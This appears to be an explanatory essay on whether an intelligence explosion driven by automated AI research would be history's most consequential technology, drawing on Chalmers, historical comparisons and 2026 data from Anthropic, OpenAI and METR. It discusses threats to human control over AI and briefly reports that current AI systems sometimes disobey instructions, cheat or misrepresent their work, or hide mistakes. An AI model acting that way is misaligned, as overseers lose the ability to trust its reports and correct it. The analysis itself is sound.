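# Is an Intelligence Explosion the Most Consequential Technological Development in History?

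## The claim and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that years of progress happen within months or less. The idea is more than sixty years old, but it has become a practical question because the companies that build the leading AI systems now use them to do much of their research.

In a short paper published on 28 September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues wrote that such an event "could be the most consequential technological development in human history". They give three reasons in their conclusion: an explosion would compress years of progress into months or less, threaten human control over AI systems, and severely erode the checks on power within and between states, companies and branches of government. "Consequential" also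 covers good effects, and elsewhere they mention medical cures arriving years or decades early.

The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress squeezed into months, so that speed cannot also be a reason for thinking the explosion important. It becomes one if the speed carries over to medicine, manufacturing, weapons and the rest of technology. The paper's introduction is clearer on this point, stating that AI systems could overtake human experts in most domains and greatly accelerate technological progress.

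Much of the attention the paper received was due to its signatories. They include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto), as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers. Pachocki and Clark are well placed to know how much research AI already does inside their companies, but they have no such advantage in judging what an explosion would do to governments or how it would compare with the steam engine. The signatories also do not speak for the whole field, since *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*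 (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether an explosion is possible, with many rejecting the idea.

The paper calls the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, and says that the productivity gains from automating research have not yet reached the level that would set one off. It lists several things that could hold an explosion back, including diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months. It also describes the effects as uncertain. AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general, which would give society more time, and AI might also speed up the work of making AI safe.

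### Research, compute and software

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work that goes into making a better AI system, including finding ideas, writing code, preparing training data, running experiments, and choosing what to try next. Automating it means having AI systems do this work instead of people. Automation comes in degrees, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), researchers have no agreed way to measure it.

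Compute is the hardware, and the time on it, that developers use to build and run AI systems. Hardware advances give developers more chips or better ones. Software advances, as Chan and colleagues use the term, improve the data, algorithms, code and working methods. A company that wants a stronger model can buy twice as many chips, or it can look for a training method that gets the same result from half as many. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also counts a model's "scaffolding" as software. Scaffolding is the added programs that let the model use tools or work through long tasks. Two of the 22 signatories, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, wrote that study, and Chan and colleagues draw on it. An intelligence explosion is software-driven if software advances produce it without more or better chips.

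Chan and colleagues concentrate on the software route because AI systems are rapidly getting better at AI R&D, and so at producing software advances, and because a developer can use an improved system in the next round of research almost immediately. Better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) roughly estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that improving a finished model takes much less. They estimate that getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a useful stock of chips takes many months, and that building new factories takes years. The software route could therefore move soonest, but it does not exclude the slower routes, and Chan and colleagues think that AI-driven improvements in hardware would make an explosion even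 more likely.

Superintelligence has no settled definition. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, compare the system with large organisations of people instead of individuals. Chan and colleagues mostly write "superhuman", and allow that a system might be superhuman at some kinds of scientific research and still poor at handling physical objects. A workable middle course is to define superintelligence as AI far more capable than the best human experts across most domains.

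### What counts as an explosion

The phrase "years into months" gives only a rough speed. Two years of progress in two months would be a twelvefold acceleration, while five years in ten months would be sixfold. Davidson and colleagues call any exact threshold "fairly arbitrary", and Chan and colleagues leave a precise test to future work.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether progress must keep accelerating to count as an intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues would include a case in which AI replaced human researchers and the pace of progress jumped, then held steady at the new level. For a software-driven explosion, Chan and colleagues more strictly require a loop that can keep accelerating AI progress without growth in compute or human labour. They also require years of progress to shrink to months, so a self-sustaining loop that accelerated slowly would not qualify.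 An objection to endless acceleration may therefore defeat the stricter version but not the looser one.

On either version, an intelligence explosion differs from three things that people often take for it.

AI has advanced quickly for a decade without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, a measure that combines spending on chips, better chips and more efficient algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. This growth is exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor each year. An intelligence explosion would be a break from this trend caused by AI's own contribution to research. Exponential growth is therefore a poor test for an explosion, although *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* includes it in its definition.

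Forethought's analysis assumes ordinary improvements, each of which helps researchers, human or artificial, make the next one sooner. The work could be spread over many copies of a model and several generations of models. The analysis does not depend on one machine rewriting itself overnight, as in popular accounts, so rejecting that story does not refute the claim.

**Rapid economic growth.** AI could improve enormously in a year while power stations, hospitals and building sites carried on much as before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" separately, as developments that might follow from an explosion in AI. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.

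### From Good to Chalmers

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds an early form of the idea of an intelligence explosion in Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959 and named it in 1965.

In a 1965 argument only a few lines long, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Many quotations stop there, but Good was already worried about control when he introduced the term "intelligence explosion".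 Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the rest of his sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. It adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Chalmers turned this into an argument with numbered steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

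1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Every step includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to build further ones, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were a lack of will and active prevention.

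Good's reasoning supports the move from AI+ to AI++, and Chalmers sets it out step by step. If a machine is more intelligent than its maker by some margin, it can build a machine that surpasses it by at least the same margin. That machine can do the same, and enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase.

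Good took for granted that a more intelligent machine can always build a better one, by a worthwhile margin. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument depends on an unstated assumption that the design step can be repeated. Chalmers calls his version the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and gives three ways it might fail: there may be an upper limit to intelligence, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

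Whether an explosion occurs depends on the size of the margin. If the gains keep halving, as in the last possibility, every machine designs a better machine, as Good said, but the series never gets more than about 21 per cent beyond its starting point, so there is no explosion.

Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what gets designed. He compares Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing comparable. The example is weak evidence because it covers a single step between two humans, while the thesis has to hold over many steps between machines. Recent work uses a more measurable substitute, the returns to research effort, which relate growth in research labour to the resulting software progress.

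Chalmers's conclusion is also much weaker on timing than the 2026 claim. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Superintelligence could therefore arrive as he argues without anyone ever making years of progress in months. He discusses pace separately as a "speed explosion", in which faster processors make for faster designers, who produce still faster processors. In principle, an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other.

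Chalmers also notes that the ability that repeatedly improves itself need not be general intelligence. It might be programming skill, which might grow enormously without bringing along the ability to cure diseases, win wars or make peace. He expected such abilities to be connected enough to make any explosion interesting, but he called the extent of the connection an open question. This matters to the claim because an explosion would have to affect more than AI research to outrank all earlier technologies.

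### The premises

Set out in Chalmers's manner, the claim made by Chan and colleagues comes to six premises.

1. AI systems can take over AI research.
2. When they do, AI progress accelerates enough to count as an intelligence explosion.
3. The explosion compresses progress in technology more widely.
4. Human control over AI systems weakens.
5. Checks on power weaken, within states and companies and between them.
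6. Together, these effects outrank those of every earlier technology.

The claim is that if an intelligence explosion happens, it could be the most consequential technological development in history. Doubts about whether AI can take over research, or whether progress would then accelerate, are doubts about whether an explosion will happen. Someone who expects a shortage of compute to keep AI progress at its present pace can still agree that an explosion would be momentous, just as someone can agree that a large asteroid strike would be momentous without expecting one. A proof that no explosion can happen would leave the claim with no practical importance, but it would not show that the stakes had been overstated.

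The claim is also hedged with "could be", which requires only that the outcome be a real possibility once an explosion is under way. A reader who puts the chance at 10 per cent can agree with it, and so can one who puts it at 90. That makes the claim hard to refute and leaves open how much anyone should do about it. Chalmers wrote that a singularity, his word for an intelligence explosion, would be "one of the most important events in the history of the planet". His wording is firmer about the effect, but it ranks the event only among the most important.

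A critic can also reject one of the premises about consequences and accept another. One critic may hold that laboratories, factories and regulators will limit the pace of technology whatever happens in AI, and still fear a loss of control, since a system needs no new factories to break into computers. Another may expect AI systems to stay obedient. That critic has, if anything, more reason to worry about checks on power, because a would-be autocrat would want an obedient superintelligence. The two dangers exclude each other in the extreme case where nobody can control the systems, because then no president or chief executive can command them. A third critic may expect checks on power to hold because rivals will soon have similar systems, and still grant that all of those systems might be hard to control.

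Someone could accept every earlier premise and still reject the final one. They might argue that farming or writing changed human life more than an intelligence explosion would. Or they might argue that the most consequential development is advanced AI itself, which would matter about as much if it took fifty years to arrive. The explosion would then be only a fast route to advanced AI. Chan and colleagues compare the money going into AI with the cost of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, but they do not rank the effects of an explosion against those of any earlier technology.

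## What makes a technology consequential

Calling an intelligence explosion the most consequential technological development in history ranks it above farming, steam power and the atomic bomb. That ranking needs criteria, which Chan and colleagues do not provide. Four criteria cover most of what people mean by "consequential": how much changes, how fast it changes, how long the change lasts, and how far the outcome depended on what people did. Developments often rank high on one and low on another. Farming transformed human life, but over thousands of years. Scientists and engineers built the first nuclear weapons within a few years, but those weapons have so far killed fewer people than many conventional wars.

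### Significance, persistence and contingency

All of the tests except speed have exact definitions. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) sets out a way to estimate how much value an event adds to the world, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A "feature" of the world is anything that adds or removes value, such as a headache, a keyboard layout or human civilisation. V is the total value the feature contributes if the event happens, and T is how long the feature then lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the differences the event makes to V and T.

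- Significance is ΔV/ΔT, the change in value for each unit of time the event adds.
- Persistence is T, the feature's whole duration once the event has happened.
- Contingency is ΔT/T, the share of that duration that exists only because of the event.

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives ΔV, since ΔT and T cancel. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, a feature can contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, the feature exists only in the middle two periods and contributes 6 units. With the event, it exists in all four and contributes 15. Persistence is therefore 4, contingency is 1/2 and significance is 9/2. Their product is 9, the difference between 15 and 6.

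In *Visualizations of the significance*, Jakob (2022) illustrates significance and persistence with an example in which the city of Oslo could spend the same money on flu vaccines or snow sculptures. Both matter for only one winter, but the vaccines have greater significance because they matter more during that time. Stone sculptures might be less pretty than snow ones, but they would have greater persistence because they would last longer.

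Low contingency is the most common reason that a famous invention is less consequential than it seems. Suppose an inventor creates a technology 20 years earlier than it would otherwise have appeared, and people use it for 1,000 years. The contingency is 2 per cent, because people would have had the technology for the other 980 years anyway. The event in the formula can be an invention, an accident or a decision. For a decision, contingency measures how far the outcome depended on it.

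The definitions work best when an event makes something last longer. If an event improves a feature without prolonging it, ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues therefore sketch an alternative in which significance is V/T, the feature's average value over its whole life, and contingency is ΔV/V, the share of its value that depends on the event. The product of significance, persistence and contingency is still ΔV, but they warn that this kind of contingency is harder to estimate.

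Neither version has a separate term for speed. A faster change counts for more only because its effects start sooner, and if those effects last thousands of years, the extra time is a small part of the total. Speed can still matter a great deal through the other factors. A fast change leaves people less time to correct mistakes, so it may turn out worse, last longer in a bad form, or depend on a few hurried decisions.

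### Farming, printing, industry and fertiliser

Nobody can calculate V for a development as large as farming. The entries below are rough judgements, and the evidence for them follows.

| Development | How much changed | How fast | How long | Dependence on particular people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Nearly all of daily life | Millennia | About 10,000 years so far | Low |
| Printing press | Much, but hard to isolate | Centuries | Over 500 years so far | Uncertain |
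| Industrial Revolution | Income, health, energy use | One to two centuries | Over 200 years so far | Disputed |
| Synthetic fertiliser | Food for nearly half of humanity | Decades | Over a century so far | Probably low |
| Nuclear weapons | Little so far, possibly everything | A few years | Over 80 years so far | High |

The best figures are for the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* compares long-run estimates of health, income, energy use, military capacity and political freedom for the centuries before and after about 1800. World income per head, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy was probably between 25 and 30 years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. For comparison,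 a universal cure for cancer would add an estimated 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States.

Muehlhauser concludes that no other transition in recorded history had an effect close to the Industrial Revolution's, for better or worse. By his estimate, the Black Death killed about 9.7 per cent of the world's population, yet life expectancy soon recovered to roughly its old level. He considers farming the best rival, but it began before written records and he has little data on it. He also found no long-run figures for happiness or social trust. He assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused the gains that followed it, a view he thinks is "quite plausibly wrong".

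Income per head may also be the wrong measure. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, argues that it hides most of what happened before 1800, because for most of history better technology allowed more people to live at about the same standard. He instead calculates an index of the world's technology by multiplying average income by the square root of population. The square root is a compromise, because each extra person puts pressure on scarce resources but also contributes labor and ideas. DeLong calls the results guesses and does not insist on the square root.

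On DeLong's index, technology grew by 0.005 per cent a year between 8000 and 3000 BCE, early in the history of farming. The rate was 0.056 per cent between 800 and 1500 CE, 0.17 per cent between 1500 and 1770, 0.33 per cent between 1770 and 1870, and at least 2.1 per cent since then. Technology would take about 14,000 years to double at the early farming rate, compared with about 33 years at the modern rate. The sharpest break therefore comes in 1870, a century after the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution.

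Industrialisation may not have been a break from earlier trends at all. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that when the size of the world economy is plotted against the time it takes to double, the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the existing trend. AI Impacts describes this analysis as very crude. If it is right, growth had been speeding up for a long time and something like industrialisation was probably coming anyway. That would make industrialisation less contingent, but its effects would be just as large. However, Muehlhauser points out that Heron built a working steam engine in the ancient world and no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other conditions were missing.

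The same index rose by only about 30 per cent in the first 5,000 years of farming, which makes farming look minor. But DeLong himself accepts that small gains in productivity changed societies more in early times than they do now, and no sizable city or state could have fed itself by hunting and gathering. One guess, published on the blog Cold Takes, is that quality of life declined noticeably as farming spread, with more people living under rigid hierarchies and in slavery. Someone who cares about average well-being might therefore judge early farming a net harm, while someone who cares about how many people live, or about what farming later made possible, could rank it first.

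Farming also scores low on contingency. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) notes that people in several places developed it independently within a short time, so history did not depend on any one group of early farmers. Yet almost any list of the most consequential developments includes farming. A development therefore does not have to be fast to be consequential. Anyone who ranks an intelligence explosion above farming because it would take months instead of millennia has to explain why the speed would make it more consequential.

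The printing press is harder to score because its effects were indirect. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by the 1450s, and DeLong's index grew about three times as fast after 1500 as before. But European ships were also opening ocean trade in those centuries, and DeLong calls the era "Imperial-Commercial", a name that doesn't single out printing. Average incomes hardly moved for another 300 years. The case for the press is that cheap books helped to spread science, which in turn helped to produce industry. Each step in that argument weakens the claim that printing itself was responsible. Printers in China and Korea had also used movable type well before Gutenberg, which suggests that the invention alone was not enough.

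Synthetic fertiliser has a much shorter chain from invention to effect. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but crops can use it only in a reactive form. Fritz Haber found a way to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch of the German company BASF turned the method into an industrial process. In a *Nature* essay, Smil (1999) ranks this as the most important invention of the twentieth century, above aeroplanes, nuclear energy, space flight, television and computers. He argues that the world's population could not have grown from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 6 billion without it, and that almost two-fifths of the people alive when he wrote would not have been alive otherwise.

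A reviewer of Smil's book on the subject thought the ranking extraordinary and suspected that the population claim was publisher's hyperbole (*More important than TV, apparently*, Times Higher Education). But Smil makes the claim himself in *Nature*, and later estimates broadly support it. *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (Our World in Data, 2017) estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of humanity, or around 4 billion people today, depends on synthetic nitrogen. The article cautions that better crop varieties, irrigation and machinery also raised harvests over the same period. If losing either fertiliser or irrigation would leave a country hungry, each "feeds" the same people, and adding the two totals counts them twice.

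How contingent Haber's process was depends on whether one imagines history without any synthetic nitrogen or only without Haber. Without synthetic nitrogen, farmers would have had to rely on manure, which was in limited supply, and on beans and other legumes, which yielded less than half as much as cereals in nineteenth-century western Europe. Our World in Data judges that neither could have filled the gap. Without Haber, someone else would probably have made the process work before long, because demand for nitrogen was high and the chemist Walther Nernst was studying the same reaction in the same years. So probably few of the billions of people who depend on the process owe their lives to Haber in particular.

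### Nuclear weapons and the difference between expected and actual effects

Nuclear weapons rank near the top of a list of consequential technologies or well down it, depending on how one counts events that did not happen. No state has used one in war since two bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and they have killed far fewer people than rifles have. If they deterred a third world war, their effect may have been large and good, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

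A technology's expected effect is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear weapons brought a one in ten chance of a war that killed half of humanity. The expected loss would be 5 per cent of the world's population, more than the 2.9 per cent that Muehlhauser estimates for the Second World War. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) reports that Toby Ord treats the arrival of nuclear weapons as the first time that human-made risks to humanity's survival exceeded natural ones.

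The gap widens if one counts future generations. In one version of their framework, MacAskill and colleagues treat the probability that a feature exists as a separate factor, alongside its significance and persistence. Suppose the feature is civilisation, which would otherwise last another 1,000 centuries. A weapon that lowers the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point then reduces civilisation's expected future by ten centuries, even if the war never comes. By this measure, a small risk of a permanent loss can outweigh an enormous benefit that lasts for a century or two.

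A technology's consequences can be counted as its actual effects or its expected effects, and both are defensible. In ordinary speech, the consequences of a thing are what followed from it, and historians mostly write about those. Policymakers need expected effects because they have to act before they know the outcome. An intelligence explosion has not happened, so all its effects are expected ones, while people usually judge farming, printing and fertiliser by what they actually did. Mixing the two measures in this way favours the intelligence explosion. Nuclear weapons are a fairer comparison, because a careful observer in 1945 could have written, with good reason to worry, that they "could be" the most consequential development in history.

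Philosophers face the same problem when they debate whether we live at the "hinge of history", Derek Parfit's phrase for a uniquely decisive time. MacAskill defines how influential a time is by how much expected good a person could do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it for later. In his example, someone in 1910 knew what Hitler would do and could have steered him away from politics, but chose not to. That person was highly influential in MacAskill's sense but changed nothing. A hunter-gatherer who could have altered the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, was at a "pivotal" moment but was not influential. A technology can likewise be hugely consequential when nobody can steer it, so evidence that an event matters does not show that people can do much about it.

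Expected effects also depend on whose probabilities are used, and from when. Mogensen objects that MacAskill says he uses our own present-day probabilities, yet supports his case by pointing to how little people in the past knew. The atomic bomb's ranking likewise depends on whether we use the odds of nuclear war as they looked in 1945, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, or after 80 years without such a war.

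MacAskill mainly argues that we are very unlikely to be among the most influential people ever, because so many people may live after us. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the starting odds of being among the million most influential are one in a million trillion. Mogensen replies that this assumes a vast future, whereas people who believe we live at the hinge of history do so because they fear the future may be cut short. A 10 per cent chance that the present generation is the last would raise those odds by at least thirteen orders of magnitude. Much of this dispute does not apply to a claim about "human history" so far, because future people are not part of the comparison.

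One of MacAskill's warnings does carry over, which is that people see the importance of what is happening around them more easily than the importance of what they take for granted. He quotes the ancient Chinese philosopher Li Si, who told his ruler that the chance to annihilate the feudal lords was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The opportunity was real and the unification of China did matter, but few people outside China would now rank it among the most important events in world history. The researchers who think AI may be the most important development ever have mostly spent their careers on AI, so they may be overrating its importance in the same way.

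### Technology, event or period

A ranking also depends on whether it compares technologies, events or periods. A technology is a method or device that people can use repeatedly, an event happens at a particular time, and a period is a stretch of years in which many technologies and events interact. The history of fertiliser includes all three. The technology is the Haber–Bosch process, which helps to feed about half the world. The event might be Haber's demonstration to two BASF chemists on 2 July 1909, or the start of commercial production on 9 September 1913, and either might have happened a few years later without much harm. The period is the twentieth century's rise in harvests, which was larger than fertiliser alone could have achieved and owed much to plant breeders and engineers.

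The Industrial Revolution ranks highly partly because it is a period rather than a single technology. Muehlhauser himself asks which events the name covers. Crawford (2022), who writes on the history of progress, complains that accounts of it focus too narrowly on steam and coal, and treats it as part of wider trends that began earlier. Defining the period more broadly makes it more consequential but less useful for judging any single technology. Steam power on its own would rank much lower. The years from 1760 to 1830, the revolution's usual dates, would also rank much lower, because most of the gains in income and life expectancy came later.

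Writers on AI switch between these units with little warning. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the opening stages of an intelligence explosion are "the most consequential technological transition in human history". A transition has no fixed length and can last decades. Chan and colleagues write of a "development", which could mean a technology, an event or a period, but an intelligence explosion as they define it is an event, because it packs years of AI progress into months or less. It should therefore be compared with other events, such as the acceleration around 1870 or the first nuclear explosion. Comparing it with farming or the whole industrial era would mean crediting it with the long-run effects of advanced AI, including those that slower progress would have brought anyway.

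## How much AI research is now done by AI

An intelligence explosion can begin only if AI systems take over most AI research. By late 2026, AI systems wrote over 90 per cent of the new code at one leading developer and led about a quarter of its research work. People still set the direction and made the most consequential decisions. Most of the figures come from the developers, who choose what to count.

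### Code, supervision and agent workdays

The share of Anthropic's merged code written by its Claude models rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80 per cent by May 2026, according to company figures reported in HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 90 per cent for November. These figures do not measure who had the idea for the code or whether it was worth writing. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

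A second Anthropic estimate, published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is meant to cover how much of AI research as a whole is done by AI. Chan and colleagues report that, by this estimate, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Pistillo and colleagues date the starting figure to February and put it at under 1 per cent.

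The estimate uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The 26 per cent is work that Claude "leads". By August, over 90 per cent of the work had reached at least the "AI collaborates" level, at which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) do large pieces under close direction, and people make the decisions and join the pieces together. With so much work at or above that level, a modest gain in reliability could have moved a lot of it into the "leads" category at once. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may therefore exaggerate how much Claude's abilities changed in those months.

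OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, reports that OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday by mid-August, and 5.7 by November. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, adds that the heaviest users, the top tenth of the researchers, went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

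These figures measure how much AI the company uses. An agent can run all day and produce nothing of value, or repeat another agent's work. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), in *Fortune*, summarized the September data by saying that agents "do three days work" for every one by a human. A count of running time can't support that claim. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its usage figures suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

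### Longer tasks and better judgement

Outside tests give some check on the companies' figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task by how long a human expert would need to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time. METR's Ajeya Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours.

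The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly and had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR would say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. By November, METR was describing the abilities most relevant to AI research as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but projects of that length are far beyond the range in which anyone has measured the trend well.

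A time horizon also doesn't measure whether a model can choose a good task. Anthropic tested this in its June report by having a model propose the next step in a research session and comparing the proposal with the human's choice. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Picking the next step is a small part of research judgement, because by then someone has already decided what the project is for.

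AI systems have also taken on some of the larger parts of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. In one Anthropic project, according to Pistillo and colleagues, agents designed all the experiments, and the only meaningful job left to a human was to set the direction. Setting the direction includes choosing a problem worth working on, and neither result shows whether AI systems can do that.

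### Where the systems still fail

GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, in which the model must find what went wrong in a piece of research. Experienced human researchers can complete these tasks, though they may need hours or days. Chan and colleagues cite this result from OpenAI's documentation and add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat, or misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI calls the agents' performance uneven in "The jagged frontier", the November instalment of its *Research acceleration*.

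Passing a test can also be easier than doing useful work. Whitfill and colleagues reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass the automatic checks in SWE-bench, a standard test of programming ability.

Even easy tasks are not fully automated. Claude's success rate on trivial problems inside Anthropic rose from just under 80 per cent in September 2025 to about 90 per cent in May 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Over the same period, its rate rose from under 40 to over 80 per cent on substantial problems and from under 20 to 76 per cent on open-ended ones.

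Errors at that rate add up over a long project. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. An agent that notices its own mistakes will do better, while one that hides them will do worse and take up the time of whoever has to check the work.

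### Why a large share need not mean a large speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work instant. The other 20 days remain, so the project goes five times faster, and no improvement in the automated part can make it faster than that. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI handles a share *p* of the original working time and does it *s* times faster, then

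speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 0.8 and *s* at 10, the project takes 28 days and the speed-up is about 3.6. If *p* were 0.26, Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads, even completing that work instantly would give a speed-up of only 1.35. AI's help with the other 74 per cent could easily matter more. Also, *p* must be a share of *time*, which may be quite different from a percentage of code or of tasks.

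By the same arithmetic, the last stretch of automation is the most valuable. Going from 80 to 90 per cent automation raises the maximum speed-up from five times to ten, and 95 per cent raises it to 20. At 100 per cent, human work no longer limits the speed-up, although experiments would still take time.

As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, people's ability to review it became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a human to respond. One can read this as a limit on how much AI speeds up research, or as a strong incentive for Anthropic to remove humans from the process.

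Estimates differ on how much an eightfold rise in code speeds up a researcher. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and tried several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. If half of a researcher's time used to go on other work, and every piece of research needed code and that other work in fixed proportion, instant coding could at most double the amount of each. Much of an eightfold rise in code would then add nothing. A commenter on Kwa's post describes a similar case, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

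Surveys of researchers do not settle how much AI contributes, because people are poor judges of how much it raises their output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) thought that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. An earlier METR trial found that AI tools in early 2025 made software developers 19 per cent slower.

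That result is out of date, and METR has had trouble replacing it. In a February update (METR, 2026), 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the tasks on which AI probably helped most, and METR regards its newer estimate as a likely lower bound.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

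The best evidence on the speed of AI research comes from measuring how fast the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented", but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's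 systems or unreleased models.

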